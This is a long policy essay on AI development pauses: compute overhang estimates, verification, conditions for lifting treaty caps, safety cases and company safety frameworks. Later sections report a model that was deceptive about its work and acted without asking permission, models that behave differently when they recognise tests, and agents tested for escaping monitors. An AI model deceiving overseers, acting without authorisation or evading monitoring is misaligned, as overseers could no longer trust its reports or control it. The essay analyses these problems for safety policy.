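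A government that joined would still be tempted to cheat. The researchers reply in Mint that the two countries are playing a repeated game, in which they face the same choice repeatedly. A country that cheats gains an advantage now but loses the benefits of cooperation once its rival finds out and resumes training, so it should keep the agreement if the future loss outweighs the immediate gain. This reasoning works for most arms agreements, but it assumes there will be a next round. A government that expected advanced AI to give it permanent superiority might cheat even if it was sure its rival would eventually notice.

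Inspectors would then have to catch cheating before it succeeded. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to place American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Because they would see the work itself, they could check compliance with rules that chip monitoring cannot verify, such as a ban on research by autonomous AI or a limit on reinforcement learning. Amodei's waiting period would need this kind of inspection if it became part of an international agreement.

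Inspections would require each company to open its methods to people working for a rival country, and an inspector who memorised a better way to train models could help that country break the agreement. Chip monitoring reveals much less about those methods but is also a much weaker form of verification. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical means of verification together. This work could begin before their governments agree on any limit.

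## What accumulates while a pause lasts

A pause stops one activity, but others that drive AI progress continue. During a halt on pretraining, for example, factories still deliver chips and engineers still find better ways to train, which would let developers move faster once the halt ended. If a company keeps training models but cannot release them, finished models can also build up. Knowledge of how to make AI safe can grow during a pause too, and gaining that knowledge is usually the reason for pausing.

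The table shows how each of these stocks would change under four kinds of pause, assuming that nobody cheats and no other restriction applies.

| What stops | Chips | Training methods | Unreleased models | Safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Grow | Improve, with help from the newest models | Build up | Grows, mostly inside the companies that have the newest models |
| Frontier training | Grow | Improve, but without tests at full scale | No new ones | Grows, but only from existing models |
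| Chip production | Stop growing once the last orders arrive | Improve | No build-up, since companies can still release them | Grows, including from new models |
| Frontier training, chip production and capability research | Stop growing | Improve little | No new ones | Grows if safety research has an exemption |

Governments could switch off or destroy surplus chips, but knowledge of training methods would remain. *The Closing Window* classes progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse. The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to "dry tinder" that could feed very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. To deter this, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction".

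### How large the jump could be

A simple formula gives the size of the overhang. Suppose the computing power available for training grows by a factor g each year. Suppose also that methods improve, so that each year a developer needs a times less compute for the same result. After a pause of T years that restrains neither, the possible jump is

(g × a)^T.

The result is in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. With g = 5 and a = 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It could therefore jump about 1.4-fold after a six-week pause and 225-fold after a two-year pause. Anthropic's delay to pretraining could create only a small overhang, while a treaty lasting several years could create a very large one.

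In the statistical model of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. By its central estimate, a 225-fold jump in training compute would raise capability about as much as three years of improvements in methods with no extra compute.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. That figure also reflects companies' willingness to spend more on each training run. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips is closer to what would accumulate during a pause. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the same data, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

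Estimates of how fast methods improve vary much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, but its results range from no improvement to 50-fold. For frontier models, the central estimate is ninefold. The table uses the sixfold figure and the growth in total chip capacity.

| What keeps growing | Yearly factors | Jump after six weeks | Jump after two years | Range after two years |
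|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods (the example above) | g = 5, a = 3 | 1.4 | 225 | – |
| Chips and methods (current estimates) | g = 3.3, a = 6 | 1.4 | 390 | 7 to 42,000 |
| Chips only | g = 3.3, a = 1 | 1.1 | 11 | 7 to 17 |
| Methods only | g = 1, a = 6 | 1.2 | 36 | 1 to 2,500 |

The widest range combines all the lowest estimates at one end and all the highest at the other, so the true value is unlikely to be near either end. Most of the uncertainty comes from methods. Stopping chip production would reduce the central estimate from 390 to 36. Stopping research would reduce it further, to 11, and make the result much easier to predict, but research is harder to police than chip production.

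These figures are upper bounds because the formula assumes that a pause doesn't affect investment or research, and that developers can use everything they have saved up on the first day after it ends. The figures could still be too low if methods improve faster than they did in the past. This might happen if a pause let companies keep using their best models for research, since METR found that AI help nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic.

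One much-discussed estimate comes from a commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong essay, who expected a three-year pause to allow a training run 32,000 times larger. The commenter multiplied a 64-fold gain from better chips by a 64-fold gain from methods and an eightfold increase in budgets. That is 32-fold a year, close to Epoch's figure for training compute multiplied by the central estimate for methods. But the chip gain looks far too high. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* cites a trend in which the computing power a fixed sum can buy doubled every 2.5 years, which amounts to a 2.3-fold gain over three years.

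### Finished models that the public cannot use

A halt on releases widens the gap between the best model inside a company and the best one its customers can use. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer has about 2.5 times as much after four months. Customers would see none of the resulting progress until the hold ended, and might then receive a model two generations newer than the one they had.

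Finished models that a company is holding back are the kind of overhang it can release most quickly. It can put a finished model on sale within a day, whereas chips are of no use until someone trains a model on them. During the hold, the company's researchers may use the model to build a successor, so the gap between internal and public models can widen faster the longer the hold lasts. Outside safety researchers and network defenders have to work with older models and may prepare for the wrong dangers.

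A halt on training that covers internal models stops the gap from widening. The gap could narrow if the company released models it had already finished and tested. The AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month wait on using new models for AI research would reverse the gap, which the group thinks would help society respond.

### The overhang argument

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* uses an example to set out the case against pausing. In it, every country bans progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifts the ban completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers immediately train much larger models, and capabilities rise rapidly until they return to their old trend. Safety researchers then have less time with each new generation of models than they would have had without the ban.

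The argument depends on three premises: that chips and methods keep accumulating during the pause, that developers can use them immediately afterwards, and that a sudden jump is more dangerous than steady growth. If all three hold, a pause might be worse than doing nothing. If they hold only in part, a pause may still help, but by less than its length suggests.

### Whether chips and methods would keep growing

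*Against argument from overhang risk* disputes the first premise. If companies could not train larger models, they would have less reason to buy chips, and chipmakers would invest less in better designs and new factories. Fewer people would enter the field. AI Impacts adds that venture capital can leave a restricted industry quickly, and that skilled people return more slowly than money once the restrictions end.

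This reply is weaker if customers can still use existing models, as most proposals for a long pause would allow. Companies would keep buying chips for inference, and they could later use many of the same chips for training. The hardwired pause would avoid this problem because its chips could only run inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also points out that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading AI companies. Commenters under the LessWrong essay noted that chipmakers plan years ahead, so a short pause might end before lower demand had much effect.

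Still, the stock of chips has been growing more because companies are spending more than because chips are improving. At the rate PauseAI cites, a fixed sum would buy only about 1.7 times as much computing power after two years, while the world's total capacity would grow 11-fold at its recent pace. Even a modest fall in investment could therefore reduce the overhang considerably.

Physical limits such as power supply also affect how fast computing capacity can grow. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's AI chips had reached the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip, and would draw over 10 gigawatts of power. Eleven times that capacity would need more than 50 gigawatts even if new chips were twice as efficient. Growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI found that new capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since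 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Whether methods would keep improving depends on how much progress requires large experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of past efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The rest amounts to an improvement of less than 10% a year. If that is right, researchers limited to today's scale would make much slower progress than the formula assumes. But some of the missing gain would come with the first larger run, because methods people already knew would work better at that scale.

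A cap on training compute would have to be low to slow research in this way. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that a cap might do so if it were set at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used for frontier models in 2025. Under a cap set at today's frontier, researchers could presumably run most of the experiments they run now. PauseAI would therefore restrict both training and research on chips and methods.

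### How quickly developers could use the surplus

The second premise is most plausible for methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that developers can apply software improvements almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. After a pause, much of that construction would already be complete. But the new chips would probably be serving customers, and a company that moved them to training would lose the revenue from those customers.

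Training also takes time. Fithian estimated four to six months for pretraining GPT-6 Astra, and RL and testing take longer still. A developer would take a large risk by going straight to a run 225 times larger than any before. Engineers learn from each increase in scale which methods still work and what breaks, so they would probably do several runs of intermediate size first. *Against argument from overhang risk* calls such steps serial dependencies and suggests that working through an overhang might take almost as long as making the same progress without a pause.

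According to the essay, many people who worry about an overhang expect the last stage before superintelligence to take only a couple of years anyway. An overhang would therefore reduce the time safety researchers have to study advanced models only if developers used it up much faster than that, perhaps in months. The essay describes this as unlikely, but it was written before AI systems were doing a large part of AI research, and they might now shorten some of the steps.

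AI Impacts looked for precedents for overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good one. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. Engines kept improving during and after the Second World War because aircraft needed them, and once private buyers could get jet engines, the record rose extremely fast for two years. Even then, it did not quite return to its old trend. The comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* added the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but this did not change the conclusion.

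Examples are scarce partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 scientists temporarily halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The Asilomar Conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules remain tighter than before the halt. This suggests that AI developers would probably still face restrictions when a pause ended.

The search is less reassuring about a pause that ends all at once, because history contains so few examples. The land speed record may also be a better match for AI than it first appears, because demand for aircraft engines kept engine makers in business while record attempts stopped, just as demand for inference could keep chipmakers in business while frontier training stopped.

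### Whether a jump is worse than steady growth

Steady growth in capability lets developers find faults in one model before they build a much stronger one. A jump could skip the models in which a fault would have been noticeable but harmless. This is a strong reason to worry about speed, but it has to be weighed against the danger of operating powerful models for longer.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this trade-off. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the danger into two parts. A model of a given capability poses some risk every month that it is in use. Each increase in capability adds a further risk, which in the model depends on the size of the increase and not on its speed. To isolate the effect of the overhang, suppose that nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. The change in total risk is then

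ΔH = δ × h − R,

where δ is the length of the pause in months, h is the monthly risk from the model people keep using, and R is the risk avoided afterwards. R is positive because developers restart with more chips and so spend less time at each dangerous level.

Gan applies this to an 18-month period of very fast progress, starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to total risk but later avoids 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability, because people spend the extra year with a more dangerous model.

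In this model, catching up quickly makes an early pause safer, contrary to the overhang argument. This result assumes that an increase in capability is no more dangerous when it happens faster. Gan notes that if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up could add risk. That seems likely if developers move too fast to test one model before training the next, but nobody has measured the effect. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's guesses and Gan's assumptions, so they illustrate how the trade-off works but don't measure its size.

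Developers could also use their extra chips for work other than catching up. Gan assumes that compute quadruples in a year and that a company normally spends half of it on capability research. After a year's pause, the company could advance at the original speed with one-eighth of its compute, which would free three-eighths for safety research or serving customers. Better methods would further reduce the compute it needs.

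A rule that loosened restrictions in steps could hold developers to that slower pace. Nora Belrose doubts that governments would manage this. Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying that countries outside the pause would start to catch up, and that political pressure would grow to lift the pause as soon as possible. Gradual lifting is therefore a better answer to the overhang argument if every leading country has joined.

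### What safety researchers gain and lose

The benefit of a pause depends on how much researchers can learn in the extra time. In Gan's scenario, each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk, and a year of it removes almost two-thirds. The real rate is unknown, and Gan chose this one so that a year's pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, in line with a judgement by the AI Futures Project.

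More computing power might help only to a limited extent. Gan assumes that moving all of a company's capability compute to safety would give safety researchers 11 times as much compute but only roughly double the speed of learning. Learning would fall to half its usual speed if the company instead used all its compute to serve customers, as the AI Futures Project's simplest pause requires.

Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would also make safety research worse by confining it to older models. In 2023 that meant GPT-4 or weaker, and Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then for a similar reason. But researchers in 2026 already have models with serious faults that nobody knows how to fix. They would probably still have useful work during a pause of a few months, but after several years they might learn little more from the same models. PauseAI would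 allow some larger training runs if developers could show that the runs would be safe.

The AI Futures Project thinks that time is most valuable late in the period of fast progress, when AI can help with safety research. Similarly, in one version of Gan's model, where research becomes more productive as AI models improve and early findings partly lose their value, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about nine months into the 18-month period.

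Waiting for the best moment to pause is risky, though. The AI Futures Project points out that the government might change its mind, or AI might pass a more dangerous milestone before people agree it has passed the previous one. An early pause also gives officials practice and makes a later one easier to impose.

### What rivals gain

If only some developers pause, the others catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies would have less to copy as they approached the American frontier.

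Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a formula. Let G be the gap in capability, r the follower's speed from its own research, and d the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader stops, the follower needs

(1/d) × ln(1 + dG/r)

months to catch up. For a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, about 80% of its initial progress must come from copying. With a lead of four months the share would be 94%, and with eight months it would be 58%. These shares follow from the AI Futures Project's estimates and are not measurements of Chinese progress.

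In the same scenario, a leader that slowed down instead of stopping could stay ahead by spending less than 1% of its compute on capability research, but only if the follower did little research of its own. That condition may not hold, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* finds that rival states probably have enough hardware to discover new methods themselves. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would also catch up in only 4.4 months. Equal compute is a more realistic assumption for two American companies.

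A pause could even strengthen the leader's position if the leader used the time to improve security. The AI Futures Project warns that without better protection, China might steal the most capable American models soon after companies had trained them. If that happened, racing ahead would gain the United States very little.

In a joint pause, neither side openly gains on the other, but the growing stock of chips lets a cheater catch up faster. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly resumes work while the leader remains paused needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the start, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two years. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret programme would therefore find it in time if it began with the pause, but not if it began a year later.

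Gan calculates that such an agreement would stop being worthwhile for the two governments after about 19 months, because deterring cheating would take ever more monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, while doubling it would prevent an agreement. The exact figures depend on values that Gan made up for what each country stands to win or lose. The effect of chip growth is easier to defend. As long as factories keep adding chips that can train frontier models, inspections must get faster each year to keep a joint pause equally safe.

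## Conditions for lifting a restriction

A joint pause becomes harder to police every year, so the governments that join one need to settle early how it will end. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, published one of the few studies of that question in July 2026. He imagines that China and the members of NATO have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. Under his scheme, the cap loosens by one step once the governments meet a "relaxation condition", while a "termination condition" ends the agreement. Finke envisages raising the cap gradually. A high enough cap has the same effect as no cap, but raising it in steps gives the governments a chance to stop partway.

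### Four tests for a condition

A good condition is accurate, meaning that the members can meet it only once the risks have fallen. Such a condition would be hard to manipulate in either direction. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy the wording of a condition, whether or not this makes AI safer. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could work just as hard to stop the members from meeting it.

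A condition for lifting a restriction should also be verifiable, so that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the members have met it. Accuracy and verifiability often conflict, because the things that reduce the danger, such as better safety research and a more resilient society, are hard to measure. Even when the wording is clear, the evidence may come from a country that the others distrust.

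Finke's remaining tests are sovereignty and precedent. Governments may change their minds about AI faster than about other matters, so they will want a plausible way to leave the agreement and are more likely to break it if they have none. They may also trust a condition more if it has worked in an earlier treaty.

When the tests conflict, Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from AI. Verifiability may deserve a higher place, because the members in Finke's scenario cannot force one another to comply, and a government that cannot tell whether its rivals have met a condition has little reason to accept the increase that follows.

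### Seven types of condition

Finke rates seven types of condition against the four tests. The ratings are his own judgement, and the columns follow his order of priority.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
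| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | – | High | – | Medium |

An agreement that sets no condition for lifting its restrictions could still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the members can end a treaty at any time if they all agree. A single government usually cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It might also cite a fundamental change that nobody foresaw as grounds for leaving. Finke thinks the most likely example is a country outside the agreement coming close to more advanced AI than the members have. Unanimous consent is fairly good evidence that the danger has passed, but one member could withhold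 consent and keep the restrictions in place long afterwards.

A fixed time limit is easy to verify and common in treaties. However, everyone with an interest in the outcome knows when to lobby, and companies that expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to race. The members might then have to restrict preparation too, which is harder to enforce.

A right to withdraw after extraordinary events protects sovereignty best. But the government that wants to leave decides what counts as extraordinary, and other members may disagree. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended it before the notice period ended, and announced it again in 2003. Some members, including the United States, still consider North Korea in violation of the treaty.

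Members could instead wait for a period without AI-related incidents. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, lists 370 incidents for 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. Anyone who wanted the restrictions to stay could deliberately cause an incident. A year without incidents while models are capped is also weak evidence about the safety of the stronger models that would follow.

A global AI project would remove the competition that makes companies hurry, but it might require more international cooperation than governments have ever managed. If lifting the restriction required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the restriction in place by staying out. The project would still need its own rules for when to slow down.

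Only progress in preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. A council of experts could judge progress by estimating the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept the estimates, since they may weigh unemployment or rogue AI differently from the experts. The council could instead check whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, like the prize problems that mathematicians publish.

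Finke describes several possible conditions for lifting a restriction. Researchers might have to prove mathematically that a useful AI system meets its safety requirements, though many developers consider this out of reach. They might have to build a model that testers cannot provoke into harmful output, or fully explain a model's outputs in terms of the concepts it uses internally. Governments might also have to publish plans for job losses and international crises. Finke doesn't recommend any of these in particular and considers none sufficient by itself, so the high rating applies to a condition that nobody has written yet.

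Finke would impose restrictions on AI at once and settle the conditions for loosening them later. This proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed themselves mainly to research. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would not delay the restrictions themselves, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

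### How existing treaties end

Finke also examined the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Some have expiry dates, and most describe how a single country can leave.

Like a compute cap, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 put numerical limits on technology that nobody had built yet. Any one country could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, but the treaty would stay in force until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. In both cases a government's interests had changed, and the arms race that the treaty addressed was not over.

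Nuclear weapons do not become safe after enough research, so the negotiators of nuclear treaties had no reason to set conditions for lifting the restrictions. Supporters of a pause on AI do expect the danger to fall, but they have few earlier agreements to copy when planning how the pause would end.

Treaties differ greatly in how quickly a country can leave. Huikuri (2023) compares three. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but it must wait three years before it can leave the Paris Agreement, and the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a withdrawal. Where a treaty allows withdrawal but sets no notice period, the default under international law is 12 months. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) finds that more than half of the agreements in one large sample depart from that default.

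*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make leaving especially hard. A government would have to give 12 months' notice and meanwhile surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The other members could still sabotage or attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. A government that left because it feared for its security would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. The draft acknowledges the difficulty, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

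### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a combination of these types. The agreement would last five years, during which the members would set up a new organisation to propose relaxation conditions. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

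A five-year pause would give researchers more time than any pause so far. The four people who drafted the treaty think it might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. The pause would also allow a large overhang to build up. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 390 times larger after five years, although a cap would probably discourage some investment in new capacity.

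The new organisation could base its proposals on evidence that nobody has today, such as how the restrictions affect safety research. But all the members would have to approve its conditions. Finke wants this so that the organisation cannot impose conditions that some governments find too lax or too strict, but it also lets a single government block them. As a variation, he suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the conditions instead.

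If the members never agree, the agreement ends, because extending it also requires their consent. A government that wants to resume the race can therefore refuse every proposal and wait. Finke does not explain what would happen if the members were still divided after the two-year extension. The draft treaty has the opposite problem. It has no end date, and the governments on its executive council must all agree to relax it, so any one of them could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. In both cases, the government that prefers the default outcome has the stronger bargaining position. Negotiators could weaken that advantage by choosing a default between ending the restrictions and keeping them unchanged, such as a small automatic increase in the cap when talks fail.

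Finke bases his four-month notice period on how quickly a data centre can be built. He imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips for a training run at the cap and starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project took about four months, so members who gave notice when construction began could resume work as the rival finished. The period is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements he compares it with. He would leave the clause out if no outside country could build frontier AI.

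Short notice makes it easier for a country to leave, but it also gives the others little time to react. If the United States or China left, the other would probably follow, so the agreement would last only as long as both wanted it. A government could also prepare data and build facilities before giving notice, leaving the others with less than four months of real warning.

### One cap, three increases

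The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. In a hypothetical schedule, the members raise this cap tenfold three times, two years apart, using one or more of Finke's candidate conditions each time. The last column of the table converts each cap into effective compute, counted from the first day.

| Year | Condition for the increase | Legal cap | Effective compute |
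|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | Nobody can provoke harmful output in an open contest | 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | Researchers can explain the outputs of models at the 10²⁵ cap | 10²⁶ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 | An expert council approves, and governments have published their plans | 10²⁷ | 7.3 × 10²⁹ |

The legal cap rises 1,000-fold, but the effective compute it allows rises 729,000-fold because training methods improve. The table uses the past trend cited in the draft treaty, in which training becomes three times as efficient each year. The treaty would restrict research to slow this trend. If the restriction stopped these gains completely, the last two columns would be identical.

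Suppose the members wanted effective compute to rise only tenfold every two years. If methods improved threefold a year, they would supply a ninefold increase over that period, so the legal cap on computing power should rise by 11%. If methods improved sixfold a year, the central estimate of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the members would have to cut the cap by about 72% every two years. Negotiators therefore need to decide whether a relaxation condition increases the permitted computing power or the permitted capability, because the two can move in opposite directions.

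Under the draft treaty, a technical body would test models trained within the cap and advise on whether to change the cap. It would also retest old models, since a new way of prompting can make them more capable. But its evidence would always come from models weaker than those the next increase would allow. In the example, the contest in year two involves models at the 10²⁴ cap, and its result allows models trained with ten times as much computing power.

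The members could lower the cap again if they discovered a problem, but this would not remove the models developers had already trained. The members therefore need to leave enough time between increases for faults to appear. Delays are also likely when several conditions must be met in sequence. If each of the three conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met on time, the chance of all three increases happening on schedule would be only 34%.

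### What a clean test record proves

A condition such as "no failures in testing" is easy to verify, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose testers try to make a system fail 3,000 times and never succeed. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^3,000.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so at 95% confidence, a clean record still allows a failure rate of up to about 0.1%. At that rate, a system used a million times would fail about 1,000 times. In general, the highest failure rate consistent with n clean trials is about 3/n. To bring this limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

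Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that real use resembles the tests. Attackers look for weak points that testers missed, then share and repeat whatever works. Finke describes a 2025 experiment with safety classifiers in which testers together spent 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten harmful questions. They often got some answers, but nobody got all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people got all ten within five days.

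The system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, a thousand variations on one scenario provide little more evidence than a single trial, because the system will probably recognise all of them by the same clue. An agreement that accepts a test record should therefore specify the number of trials, who designs them and the acceptable failure rate. A failure rate of 0.1% may be tolerable for rude answers but would be far too high for help with a biological weapon, for which no realistic number of trials could establish a low enough rate.

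### Safety cases as a condition for resuming

When testing alone cannot show whether a system is safe enough, a developer can combine it with other evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to development, including training, so a regulator could require one before a company resumes a paused training run as well as before it releases a model.

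In most safety cases for frontier AI, developers argue that the model cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to try. The first argument gets weaker with each new generation of models. OpenAI relied mainly on safeguards when it ended its September pause, because it had tested whether agents could escape without its monitors detecting them.

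GPT-6.1 Astra shows how the argument from good behaviour can fail. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. Since that would change how the model behaves, the company would need new evidence about the retrained model.

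OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, during its training pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

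The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating from their training data, attack their own isolated environments to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They should also track how often a model realises it is in a test and block the run when this passes a set threshold, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of a clean test record.

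An alert can also lead to another pause after training has resumed. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a rule that would automatically pause a run if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Any one of several senior managers could also veto a run, and their performance reviews would take the run's safety case into account.

The September guidelines apply only to RL. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews for moving a model from research to internal use and then to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It relies more on the model's own behaviour at later stages, so a safety case for training does not carry over to release.

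Lifting a restriction depends largely on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI wants monitorability to be the main condition for crossing the first of its proposed shared limits on capability. But the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If that continues, each limit would be harder to cross than the last unless monitoring methods improved faster than the models.

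Mowshowitz doubted that the September guidelines would be enough, but thought that following them fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current position. The guidelines contain no standard for how convincing a safety case has to be. The developer also writes the case, so it has an interest in leaving out contrary evidence. An outside reviewer with access to the same records could look for that evidence.

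### What company frameworks leave out

Most leading developers already have written policies for dangerous models. In an early comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient. A condition for halting work doesn't necessarily specify when it can resume. Finke encourages companies to turn their necessary conditions for releasing a model into sufficient ones, which could be used in an international agreement.

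*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%.

According to a review of AI companies' safety policies, a good policy pairs each level of danger with a measurable level of protection, and commits the company to pause if it cannot provide that protection. Reaching that level of protection would also work as the condition for resuming. Most of the policies reviewed were much vaguer. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so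 an outsider could not calculate how good its safeguards needed to be.

Several companies also measured their risk against that of competitors. If one lowered its standards, the others could lower theirs and still comply with their own policies. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which would check whether a company had met its conditions before it resumed.

A faulty model's influence can remain after it is withdrawn, because other models, including its successor, may have learned from it. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or to grade other models, so that they can undo the effects.

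Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and several of those policies have since changed. But written commitments now have some legal weight. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises only to "consider" a pause, it would be hard to show that it had broken that promise.

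### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice had to decide how to restart research that they or the government had stopped. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The halt was voluntary, and scientists appear to have respected it.

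About seven months later, researchers at the Asilomar Conference in California agreed to resume most of this work, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach for the research it funded. It began to loosen them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than scientists had feared.

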